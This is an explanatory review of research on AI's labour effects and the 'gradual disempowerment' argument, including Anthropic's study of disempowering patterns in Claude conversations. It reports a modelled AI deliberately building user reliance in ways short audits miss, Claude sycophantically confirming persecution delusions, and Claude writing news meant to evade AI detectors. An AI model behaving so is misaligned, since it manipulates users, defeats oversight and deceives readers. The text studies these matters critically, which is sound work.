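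Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for signs that AI was harming employment among recent graduates, who should be affected first. They used data for June to August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the official US household survey, on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They compared this group with the same age group in the previous four summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree.

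Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports that unemployment among recent graduates was 7.3 per cent, within the range of 6.3 to 7.8 per cent in earlier summers. When Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, the rate was nearly two points higher, but the increase for 2026 was still not statistically significant. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports that unemployment in the most AI-exposed occupations moved in the direction expected if AI were doing harm, but not by a statistically significant amount. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of a link with remote work.

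A household survey can easily miss a moderate effect in such a narrow group. With an illustrative sample of 1,000 recent graduates each summer, a measured unemployment rate of 7.3 per cent would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The payroll study also measured a different outcome from unemployment. A graduate who wanted to write software but works in a café counts as employed, so young people can lose access to exposed occupations without any rise in the unemployment rate.

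The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* reports that New York Fed researchers attributed 64 per cent of the rise in graduate unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 to 3.7 per cent, so remote work would account for only about 0.4 percentage points.

### Which assumptions the records can test

Researchers can already check the cost savings in Acemoglu's formula by repeating task experiments as models improve. They can also track the share of tasks that firms automate, though the 4.6 per cent figure is a ten-year forecast, so a low share in 2026 would not rule out a higher one in 2034. Asking firms which tasks they have stopped giving to people would be more informative than asking whether staff use a chatbot.

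The claim that new tasks will make up for lost ones is also partly testable. Humlum and Vestergaard counted how many people had new tasks, but not how many hours those tasks took. If AI removes a day's work each week and checking its output takes an hour, the new task replaces only a small part of the lost work. A later round of the survey could measure the hours.

The dispute over remote work should become easier to resolve if remote work and AI use stop changing together. Lambert and Schindler's account implies that junior hiring will recover where firms bring staff back to the office or get better at training them remotely. If AI is the main cause, hiring should keep falling in those firms as they automate more of the work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a review of the research, treats both the size of AI's effect on junior hiring and the reason for it as unresolved. Fairlie and Wu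 warn that graduates from 2027 onwards could be affected more than those of 2026 if firms use AI more intensively.

These records do not test Korinek and Suh's central assumption, which concerns tasks that machines cannot yet do. If there is a limit to the work humans can do, faster progress in AI would mean that machines reach it sooner, but would not show that the limit exists. The forecast that people will lose all economic influence depends on AI replacing far more labour than it has in any of these data. So although a payroll study that finds no sign of mass unemployment is good evidence about AI's effects up to June 2026, it is very weak evidence about an economy in which machines can do nearly everything.

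## The gradual disempowerment argument and its evidence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if machines eventually take over nearly all paid work, people would lose far more than their wages. Companies, governments and cultures have had to look after people to some extent because they could not function without them. Once AI can replace people in all three, that reason disappears. The loss would come in small steps that each made sense to whoever took them, and no AI would need to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction or something comparable, and say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

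### Six claims and what supports them

The argument consists of six claims. Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned to the extent that it produces what people want.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. The economy, culture and the state broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will | Economic data and historical examples |
| 2. People keep these systems aligned deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their labour and thought | Historical research and reasoning |
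| 3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken | Analogy with oil-rich states, and reasoning |
| 4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | Reasoning, with examples from social media |
| 5. Misalignment in one system aggravates it in the others | Historical examples and reasoning |
| 6. If the systems become misaligned enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not survive | Reasoning |

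Two statistics support the first claim. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the first is a share of the nation's income and the second a share of its spending. Most income therefore still pays for human work, and households do most of the buying.

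The figures for the labour share and consumer spending do not show what would happen if either fell. The labour share survived a century of mechanisation, which if anything suggests it will survive AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may be able to do the complex work too. A historical average can't test that possibility, which Korinek and Suh examine in their wage models. Consumer spending also need not fall in proportion to wages, because people spend income from pensions, investments and benefits.

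Pay can rise while the labour share falls. If the economy triples in size while labour's share halves from 60 to 30 per cent, total wages rise by half (0.3 × 3 = 0.9, compared with 0.6). Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer but steer a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

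The argument about culture draws on evolutionary theory. Ideologies that badly damaged their followers have tended to die out with the communities that held them, but AI could keep such an ideology going without healthy human followers. The nearest thing to present-day evidence is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their writing entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the harm was small. The episode suggests that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI to another through published text. But it is poor evidence that people lose control of such patterns, because people did much of the publishing and companies now usually modify their chatbots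 to prevent such behaviour.

The argument about government has more historical support. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's work on how this need made states more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has reasons to fund schools and extend the vote. But Tilly's history covers states that came to need their people more, while the third claim is about states that need them less.

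For the fifth claim, the best example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both politics and public attitudes. Remedies can also shift a problem from one system to another. If wages disappear and the government supports everyone instead, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. These examples show that problems can spread between systems, but corrections can spread the same way. Governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising, partly because attitudes to smoking had changed.

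The six claims do not yield a probability. Kulveit and colleagues do quote one, but it is the personal judgement of Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who believes there is an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out.

### Oil money and democracy

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives largely on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its people's work. People who pay no tax have less reason to get involved in politics, and a government with its own money can use it to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by AI. The premise about rentier states, unlike most of their argument, is supported by decades of data.

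Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for differences such as income, and the pattern was not confined to the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments taxed less and spent more, they put more money into their armed forces, and growth based on oil did not move people into the industrial and service jobs that accompanied demands for democracy elsewhere.

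Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with a lot of oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. A country with weak institutions might fail both to become democratic and to develop other industries, so that oil makes up most of its exports. Haber and Menaldo therefore assembled much longer historical records and tested whether individual countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on natural resources. They found no such tendency, and many of their estimates associated greater reliance with more democracy.

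Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect had changed over time. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then took control of the industry and its revenue. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth hindered transitions to democracy only after this change.

Haber and Menaldo's result is serious evidence against any general rule that resource income makes governments less democratic. The reply fits the rentier explanation well, since oil money should matter politically only when the government receives it. But researchers found this effect by splitting the data after an earlier study had found none, so it deserves more caution than an effect they had predicted. Oil has probably helped some autocratic governments survive since the 1970s. It is much harder to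 argue from this that new revenue would turn an established democracy into an autocracy. Norway, for example, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

Whether AI revenue would work like oil revenue also depends on who collects it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), on British tax policy, finds that ordinary corporate tax would capture almost none of the lasting profit from AI, because firms pay that profit to the AI's owners as a licence fee and deduct the fee before tax. For example, if a British firm has £100 left after its other costs and pays £95 of it to a foreign AI company, a 25 per cent tax on the remaining £5 raises £1.25. Without a levy on AI revenue itself, Britain would look more like an oil producer of the 1950s than like Saudi Arabia today. Its citizens might still lose influence, but not because AI had made their government rich.

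In another respect, the comparison with oil states may understate the danger. Oil states still need people to staff the army, the police and the ministries, and those people can refuse orders or support a coup. A government that automated these jobs would escape that constraint as well, and oil states provide no evidence about what would happen then.

Some later writers treat the analogy as settled. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong for at least Saudi Arabia, where many citizens live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed. The country therefore illustrates relative disempowerment better than destitution. The tax would also make governments more dependent on AI revenue, and that dependence is supposed to weaken their interest in citizens. Kulveit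 and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue, but they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps.

### Whether AIs would have to collude

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, calls the gradual disempowerment argument one of the smarter arguments he has seen but remains "very far from convinced". He points out that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against him, but that this hardly ever happens because people don't collude on that scale. He sees no argument that AIs would do so either. He expects AI to have many owners who keep one another in check, because Chinese and American systems are unlikely to work together and developers can copy models such as DeepSeek's cheaply. He thinks a serious attempt to model worldwide collusion between AIs would point away from disempowerment.

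Kulveit and colleagues don't assume any collusion, a subject on which Cowen may well be right. In their account, a company hands decisions to AI because it would otherwise lose to competitors that do, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. Research on pricing software has shown how customers can end up worse off without any agreement between sellers. More owners would not necessarily help, because competition between owners creates the pressure.

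A more relevant model would estimate how much a firm loses by keeping people in charge, and whether governments could stop firms from competing by reducing human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues do not provide one. Their claim that companies with strict human oversight would fall behind is plausible for trading or logistics, but customers or regulators might insist on human judgement in other industries.

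Cowen also asks when humans were ever in control. The first claim requires only that social systems broadly give people what they want, not that humans were in control. But his question matters in practice, because without an estimate of how much influence ordinary people have now, nobody can say how much they have lost.

### Whether anyone would be left in charge

Tom Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of the argument turn into one of two more familiar risks. Either AI is misaligned in the technical sense, meaning it pursues goals its users don't share, or a small number of people end up with nearly all the power. He makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. Three of the gradual disempowerment paper's authors replied to the notes.

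He argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the machines' owners, who are people. Even if AIs earned wages, it would be easy to make more AIs, so competition could push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could tax anything left over. Most of humanity might do badly, but some people would be richer than ever.

Davidson also doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI to warn them, and there would be few enough of them to negotiate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

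In the discussion below Davidson's post, Kulveit answers that people could lose power even if AI does what its developers want. He assumes that a government department's AI would serve the department rather than its nominal head. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings. It still acts in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say over the taxes or the money. Kulveit adds that shares are only as safe as the state that enforces property rights.

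The British example is less gradual than it sounds. Another commenter pointed out that Charles I was executed after defying Parliament and that James II was deposed. The power they lost also went to other people. So the history shows that a formal title can outlast the power behind it, but not that an institution can escape human control entirely.

David Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as a coup. He also described how leaders might give up power knowingly. Someone might agree to let an AI take over after a hundred years of wealth, and once a few people make such bargains, others have to do the same to keep up. Davidson replied that a person with well-aligned AI could hand over power to a system that represented their interests. Krueger responded that such a system might exist but perform worse, in which case competition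 would stop people from using it.

David Duvenaud, also an author, questioned whether ordinary people could live off investments. He noted that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Losing your savings is also less dangerous when you can still earn a wage. Both points seem right, but they support Davidson's second possibility. If only some people may buy into the most profitable companies, wealth and power will collect among them.

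Davidson tried to build a stronger version of the argument. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, whose AIs do not seek power but don't fully serve people either. People who use these AIs get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify using them, and most prefer AI that tells them nothing uncomfortable. Eventually, to stay competitive, people must use AIs that return a tiny part of the value they create and divert over 99 per cent to their own ends. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought cultural change on that scale unlikely.

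The dispute is partly about how well an AI must serve people to count as aligned, and partly about whether an institution's leaders can still change its course once AI does its work. Robodebt offers a little evidence for each side. The department kept pursuing savings despite its own lawyers' warnings, much as Kulveit would expect of an institution with interests of its own, but ministers could have ended the scheme at any time. Davidson has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether everyone would lose power, since even the most detailed story of how that might happen relies on misaligned AI. The distinction between everyone losing power and only some people losing it may not matter much to those who own little and don't run any institution.

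### The missing opposition

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says the argument draws only superficially on sociology, economics and history. In his view, it includes feedback that makes the damage worse but none that slows it, so the society it describes moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict and organised resistance to change the course of events. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

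This is a fair criticism of the claim that the loss would be irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance might fail, such as that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics, and police with advanced AI could break up protests before they grew. But they offer no evidence of how often resistance to a profitable technology fails. A study of past campaigns against such technologies would help estimate this, if the campaigns were chosen without regard to whether they succeeded.

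Jedlička does not supply this evidence either. He uses examples such as the history of weapons and the growth of the internet to illustrate recurring patterns, not to make predictions. The examples make a wider range of futures plausible but do not show which are likely.

### What formal models add

Formal modellers have to define power and state exactly what reduces it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, does this for an AI that can only give advice to one person. He defines the person's power as the best outcome they can guarantee, whatever the AI says. The share of their behaviour that follows the advice is ε, and after each message it becomes

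new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where η measures how strongly the message builds reliance and δ how quickly reliance fades. Flattery, for instance, might have a high η.

The AI in the model tries to win the user's approval. A message that builds reliance earns c less approval than the most helpful answer. But someone who already relies on the AI questions it less, so each unit of reliance adds α to the approval it receives in every later round. In Oberman's numerical example, c is 0.1, α is 1, η is 0.01, reliance does not fade, and each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before. Starting from no reliance, the first such message costs 0.1 and brings in

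0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

over a session of n rounds. This comes to 0.097 for 15 rounds and 0.102 for 16. The best strategy for the AI is therefore to answer helpfully throughout a 15-round session, but to begin a 16-round session by building reliance. If its memory never resets, it keeps building for 64 rounds, by which time the person follows its advice about 47 per cent of the time.

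An auditor who tested this AI only in short conversations would find nothing wrong. A limit on influence checked only once, at launch, gives no protection, because the AI's messages later increase the person's reliance. Oberman proves that a cap enforced from outside the conversation limits how much of their guarantee the person can lose, and that wiping the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed.

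In the 16-round session, the AI builds reliance once and raises it to 1 per cent, so the jump at that length marks a change in incentives much more than a change in the person's power. The model assumes, without evidence of its own, that reliance raises approval. It does not account for changes in what people want, or for people who use advice to form their own plans.

Oberman's model covers one adviser, not a whole society. It has no employers, taxes or elections, so it can represent growing dependence on AI but not the spread of problems from the economy to the state. He describes his guarantee as "per-relationship, not systemic", and adds that the people who enforced a cap on society's behalf would themselves be using AI.

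Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, add a bystander, someone affected by an AI that is trying to help another person. They measure the bystander's "empowerment" as the amount of information, in bits, that the bystander's next few actions carry about where things end up. Suppose a bystander is equally likely to step left, step right or stay put, and each choice leads to a different square. The bystander's empowerment is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a box blocks the way left, stepping left and staying put lead to the same square, and empowerment falls to about 0.92 bits. An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over time is lower than it would be with an assistant that acted at random.

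Yang and colleagues trained assistants on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, using 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability. Bystanders lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts. Both the highest and lowest rates came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was 96 per cent when the assistant worked out the user's goal and pursued it, and 27 per cent when it tried to increase the user's empowerment. The assistant's goal therefore mattered as much as its abilities. Assistants sometimes did harm by doing nothing, as when one left a box that trapped the bystander in a corner the user never needed to visit. In preliminary tests, assistants that gave both people's empowerment equal weight harmed bystanders much less, but the user achieved less.

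These percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much they lost. The simulated people also could not adapt, complain or get an assistant of their own, so the rates are not reliable estimates for workplaces or cities. The experiment does show that an AI can reduce one person's power while faithfully serving another. This supports Davidson's view, because it means power can shift between people without any misaligned AI.

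In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to simulate a whole society. Its institutions keep responding to visible crises, hand more decisions to AI, and lose the capacity to plan or to object. Human capacity passes a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These timelines depend on the assumed rate of that decline. There is no historical evidence for the rate because no society has yet governed itself through AGI, so the timelines should not be treated as forecasts.

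### What to measure

Davidson argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. They can use that time only if someone tracks the process, and Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for doing this in each of the three systems.

For the economy, "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share as a separate category, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. Statistical agencies already publish the labour share. National accounts have no separate entry for AI, whose earnings mostly appear within company profits, and firms do not generally have to disclose which decisions they leave to software. Payroll records and surveys of chatbot use measure employment and AI use, but not whether people or AI make the decisions.

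The proposed cultural indicators include the share of popular content that people create, the number and depth of relationships between people and AI, and how well AI can persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) starts on part of this by looking for signs of disempowerment in real chatbot use, though it considers the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe to be a more permanent and structural form. Measuring the human share of content is harder because it requires a reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI produced each item.

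For politics, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and how much democratic procedures still affect outcomes. Researchers can already count the words and cross-references in laws, and political scientists already compare government policy with public opinion. Both are imperfect measures of how much influence people are losing to AI. Laws were becoming more complicated long before AI, and a government could adopt popular policies because an AI recommended them, even if voters had no influence on the decision.

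Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people decide from AI that decides for them. Counting how often staff overrule a system isn't enough, since they may agree because the system is right or because they have stopped checking. A software fault in Allegheny accidentally provided a better test by showing staff the wrong scores. Agencies could get similar information safely by withholding the AI's recommendation from a random sample of decisions each year, as the Colorado trial did with its risk score. If unaided decisions got worse over time on cases of similar difficulty, staff would be losing the ability to decide well without the system. The first round would have to take place while they still could.

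## Measuring disempowerment in 1.5 million chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors, adds some data on real use to the gradual disempowerment argument. They searched 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs that people were giving up their own judgment. But each conversation is between one person and one assistant, while the original argument is about whole economies, cultures and states.

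### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might pressure them into putting economic needs first, although they care more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, and they submit it because they are short of time.

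Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still gets where they want to go. Having few options does not count either, so even a prisoner can be situationally empowered. Sharma and colleagues chose this narrow definition partly because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. The definition leaves out much of what Kulveit and colleagues feared. A worker replaced by a machine may have no influence over anything, yet would not count as disempowered if they see the world accurately and act on their own values.

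A transcript rarely shows what someone deeply values, so the study mainly measures disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of the three distortions. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and shapes how the patient understands their illness. This gives the doctor the potential to disempower the patient, though a good doctor doesn't do so. They counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained evidence of it, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

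### How the models rated conversations

The sample was 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations that had little bearing on the question, such as routine coding, or in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35 per cent of the sample.

A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic would be mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot would be severe. Opus also rated four "amplifying factors": treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Where it rated the potential moderate or severe, it checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.

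To learn what these conversations were like without reading them, the researchers had Opus summarise the behaviour in each one. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group. In one group, people asked Claude to word nearly every message to a romantic interest, and Claude wrote them, adding emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Grouping can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. But the researchers could not open a conversation that puzzled them, and they noticed during development that the descriptions did not always match the transcripts.

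### What they found

The middle column below comes from dividing the paper's counts of conversations by the size of the sample.

| Distortion of | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | about 0.05% | 0.53% | none found |
| Actions | about 0.02% | 0.88% | 0.018% |

About a tenth of the conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs also contained signs that this had happened. The equivalent share for actions was about one in fifty. In the conversations about beliefs, Claude seldom invented facts. It much more often agreed emphatically with a suspicion the user already had, such as that colleagues were conspiring against them.

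The topic made a large difference. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5 per cent for health and under 1 per cent for software development. (The chart in Anthropic's own summary puts the relationships figure nearer 9.5 per cent.)

Small rates can still produce large numbers. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, severe potential to distort beliefs would appear in

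100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

conversations daily. This assumes that Claude's rate applies to other chatbots, whose users and behaviour may differ. It also counts conversations, not people. Over 30 days the total would be 2.28 million, which could mean 2.28 million people having one such conversation each, or 76,000 people having one every day. The second possibility is much more worrying for the people concerned, and the study can't distinguish the two because it never linked one person's conversations together.

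Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or down. Conversations that Opus flagged as having moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three types of distortion. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was below average where they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, partly because Opus used regret as one of the signs for identifying these cases.

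The ratings matter because AI companies use human feedback in training. If people give high ratings to answers that take over their decisions, training could make such answers more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and checked whether picking the higher-scoring ones increased the share that were disempowering. It made little difference in either direction. The approval data suggest a reason chatbots could get worse, but this one test gives little sign that Anthropic's training was encouraging disempowering answers, and no sign that it was strongly discouraging them.

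### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked further back using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

This was soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the new models caused it. The increase built up over several months, whereas a change in the model alone would more likely have produced a sudden jump. A shift towards riskier topics does not fully explain the increase either, because the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

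Better models could even have caused the increase, because users would have had fewer failures to report. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 30 with disempowerment potential and 400 complaints about broken code. If an improved model cuts the complaints to 100, the total falls to 700, and the share made up by the same 30 conversations rises from 3 to 4.3 per cent.

Anthropic also reports that sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs, so the increase seems more likely to reflect changes in users, or in who leaves ratings, than Claude becoming more sycophantic. Testing this inference would require giving the same requests to old and new models.

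### What the ratings measure

The study's construct validity depends first on whether Opus applied the rating scale as a person would. To check this, a human labeller rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched the human exactly in 74 per cent of ratings and came within one level in 96 per cent. The second figure overstates the agreement, because two people choosing at random on a four-level scale would land within one level of each other 62.5 per cent of the time (10 of the 16 possible pairs). The check also used only one labeller, so it doesn't show how often two people would have agreed.

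An error of one level matters because the headline figure covers only severe cases. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If Opus wrongly rated 5 per cent of the moderate cases as severe, they would make up about a quarter of all cases rated severe.

A rare finding is also very sensitive to false alarms. Opus rated about 1 per cent of the conversations that passed the screen as severe for beliefs (0.076 / 7.35), so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce nearly the whole result. Fifty conversations are too few to rule this out, since even a perfect score on 50 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 per cent.

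Most of the severe cases are probably not false alarms, because the group descriptions contain recognisable behaviour, such as Claude replying "CONFIRMED" to elaborate stories of persecution. The screen also lowered the figures, since in a separate test it discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. But the uncertainty is much wider than the published interval for actual distortion of beliefs, 0.045 to 0.052 per cent, which covers only sampling error. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

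Even a perfectly consistent rater would face the harder problem that transcripts often don't show what is true. In one group of conversations, users described their spouses as abusive and Claude agreed that it was "textbook abuse". Opus rated these conversations as having moderate potential to distort beliefs, but some of the users were presumably right about their marriages. The rating captures Claude's overconfidence after hearing one side of the story, which is a fault worth measuring but is not the same as a false belief.

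Regret is an ambiguous sign for a similar reason. Someone whose declaration of love is rejected may write "it wasn't me" even if the message expressed what they felt when they sent it. Other people may regret a message but never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual distortion are probably lower bounds because so much goes unreported, which is reasonable as long as there are few false alarms.

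Conversations that scored higher on amplifying factors such as dependence or vulnerability also tended to score higher on disempowerment potential. But the same model rated both from the same text, so a sentence like "you know better than me" could raise both scores. The scale for treating the AI as an authority also flagged users who did the opposite. In a set of 539 flagged conversations, the second most common pattern was users making Claude call them "Master".

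Independent researchers can't easily check any of this. Anthropic supplied the conversations and the models that rated them, and two of the four authors were from the company. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped to write "Gradual Disempowerment". A company has a reason to find that harm is rare, and people who have warned of a danger have a reason to find signs of it. These biases may not cancel out. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, included *Who's in Charge?* in its 2026 programme, but its reviewers presumably had no access to the transcripts.

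The rating instructions are public, so other researchers could apply them elsewhere. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, is an obvious place to start. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used it for a different study and released all the data and code needed to repeat the analysis. No independent replication of Sharma and colleagues' rates seems to have appeared yet. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches their categories to a set of lessons on using AI, but it takes the categories as given and acknowledges that the matching was done after reading their paper.

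### What users could add

*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that outside auditors miss harms that depend on how a person interprets a conversation. Most audits test a chatbot with invented prompts and no memory of earlier exchanges. But chatbots increasingly adapt to each user, and two people from the same demographic group may react to the same answer in opposite ways. One person's reaction can also change. In Cha's example, a user at first enjoys recommendations for food from their own culture but later finds them reductive.

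Cha proposes letting users mark the moment when an answer feels wrong and, if they wish, explain why. Other users could adopt, reject or revise these explanations, so nobody has to explain every problem from scratch. She recognises that the work would still fall most heavily on the people whom the chatbot's defaults suit least, and that they might have to reveal sensitive facts to a company they don't trust.

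Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations, so the objection to invented prompts does not apply to their study, but the objection about interpretation still does. A person who writes awkwardly in their second language may feel that Claude's draft expresses what they meant better than they could have. Opus could detect only that they accepted the text without changes. An interviewer could ask whether they sent it, what they would have written alone, and whether they still stand behind it.

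Interviews would help much less with false beliefs. Cha limits her argument to harms that users can recognise and report, and most of the people who seemed to have adopted conspiracy theories from Claude expressed no regret. Users may also be unable to judge an AI's influence when they try. In the interview study *AI and My Values* (2026), participants who could see the AI's reasoning still could not tell whether it served their interests or a hidden purpose.

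Experiments can measure a change of belief without relying on people to notice it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an AI agent with a hidden objective. Those who saw its manipulative tactics pointed out during the conversation shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78 per cent less than the others. The paper adds that users may recognise manipulation and still follow the advice, or reject the advice without spotting the manipulation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Such a shift need not be a distortion, but it is a reason not to read much into the zero for value judgments in Sharma and colleagues' results.

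Anthropic could test the ratings directly by inviting users from conversations at every level, including "none", to an interview a few weeks later, with an interviewer who didn't know the rating. The December sample contained about 1,140 conversations rated severe for beliefs. If one in ten of those users agreed, there would be over 100 interviews, enough to show whether people whose conversations were rated severe were worse off. People in crisis or experiencing delusions would probably be the least likely to take part.

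### From conversations to institutions

Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual disempowerment might lead to the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI that works alone. The people in these teams may rely on the AI so heavily that the work no longer reflects their values. If the teams are still faster or cheaper than people working alone, they will win the business, and more of the economy and culture will come from work that nobody's values have shaped.

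The December data provide only limited evidence on the first step, that people give up judgment in their work. They come from consumer accounts, and disempowerment potential was lowest in the topics closest to paid work, at about 1.2 per cent for business and finance and about 3 per cent for legal and government matters in Anthropic's chart. The next step is that the team's output changes as a result. Sharma and colleagues support this with an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions in the finished text. Nobody has shown that firms whose teams give up judgment in this way outcompete firms whose staff keep more control, or that the changes add up across an institution instead of cancelling out.

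Whether these cases cancel out may matter more than how common they are. Suppose 10 million voters discuss an election with the same chatbot, and 0.076 per cent of them (7,600 people) change their vote because of it. The typical net effect is about √7,600, or 87 votes, if each is equally likely to move towards either party, but 7,600 votes if they all move the same way. A slight slant that swayed 1 per cent of voters in the same direction would move 100,000 votes, even though a rater reading those conversations one by one might score nearly all of them "none". The rate of severe cases is therefore a poor guide to a chatbot's influence on an institution.

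The person harmed may also be someone outside the conversation. In about 50 of the cases rated moderate for actions, users had Claude write complete news articles, mostly on military and political subjects, with instructions to evade software that detects AI writing. The scale treats these users as the people at risk because they handed over the writing. But they may have got what they wanted, while their readers did not know that an AI had written the news.

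Low rates of situational disempowerment would not refute the society-wide argument. Sharma and colleagues accept that people could lose their influence over institutions whether or not they are situationally disempowered. An official who understands the facts and acts on her own values is not disempowered in this sense, even if her department has stopped taking her advice.

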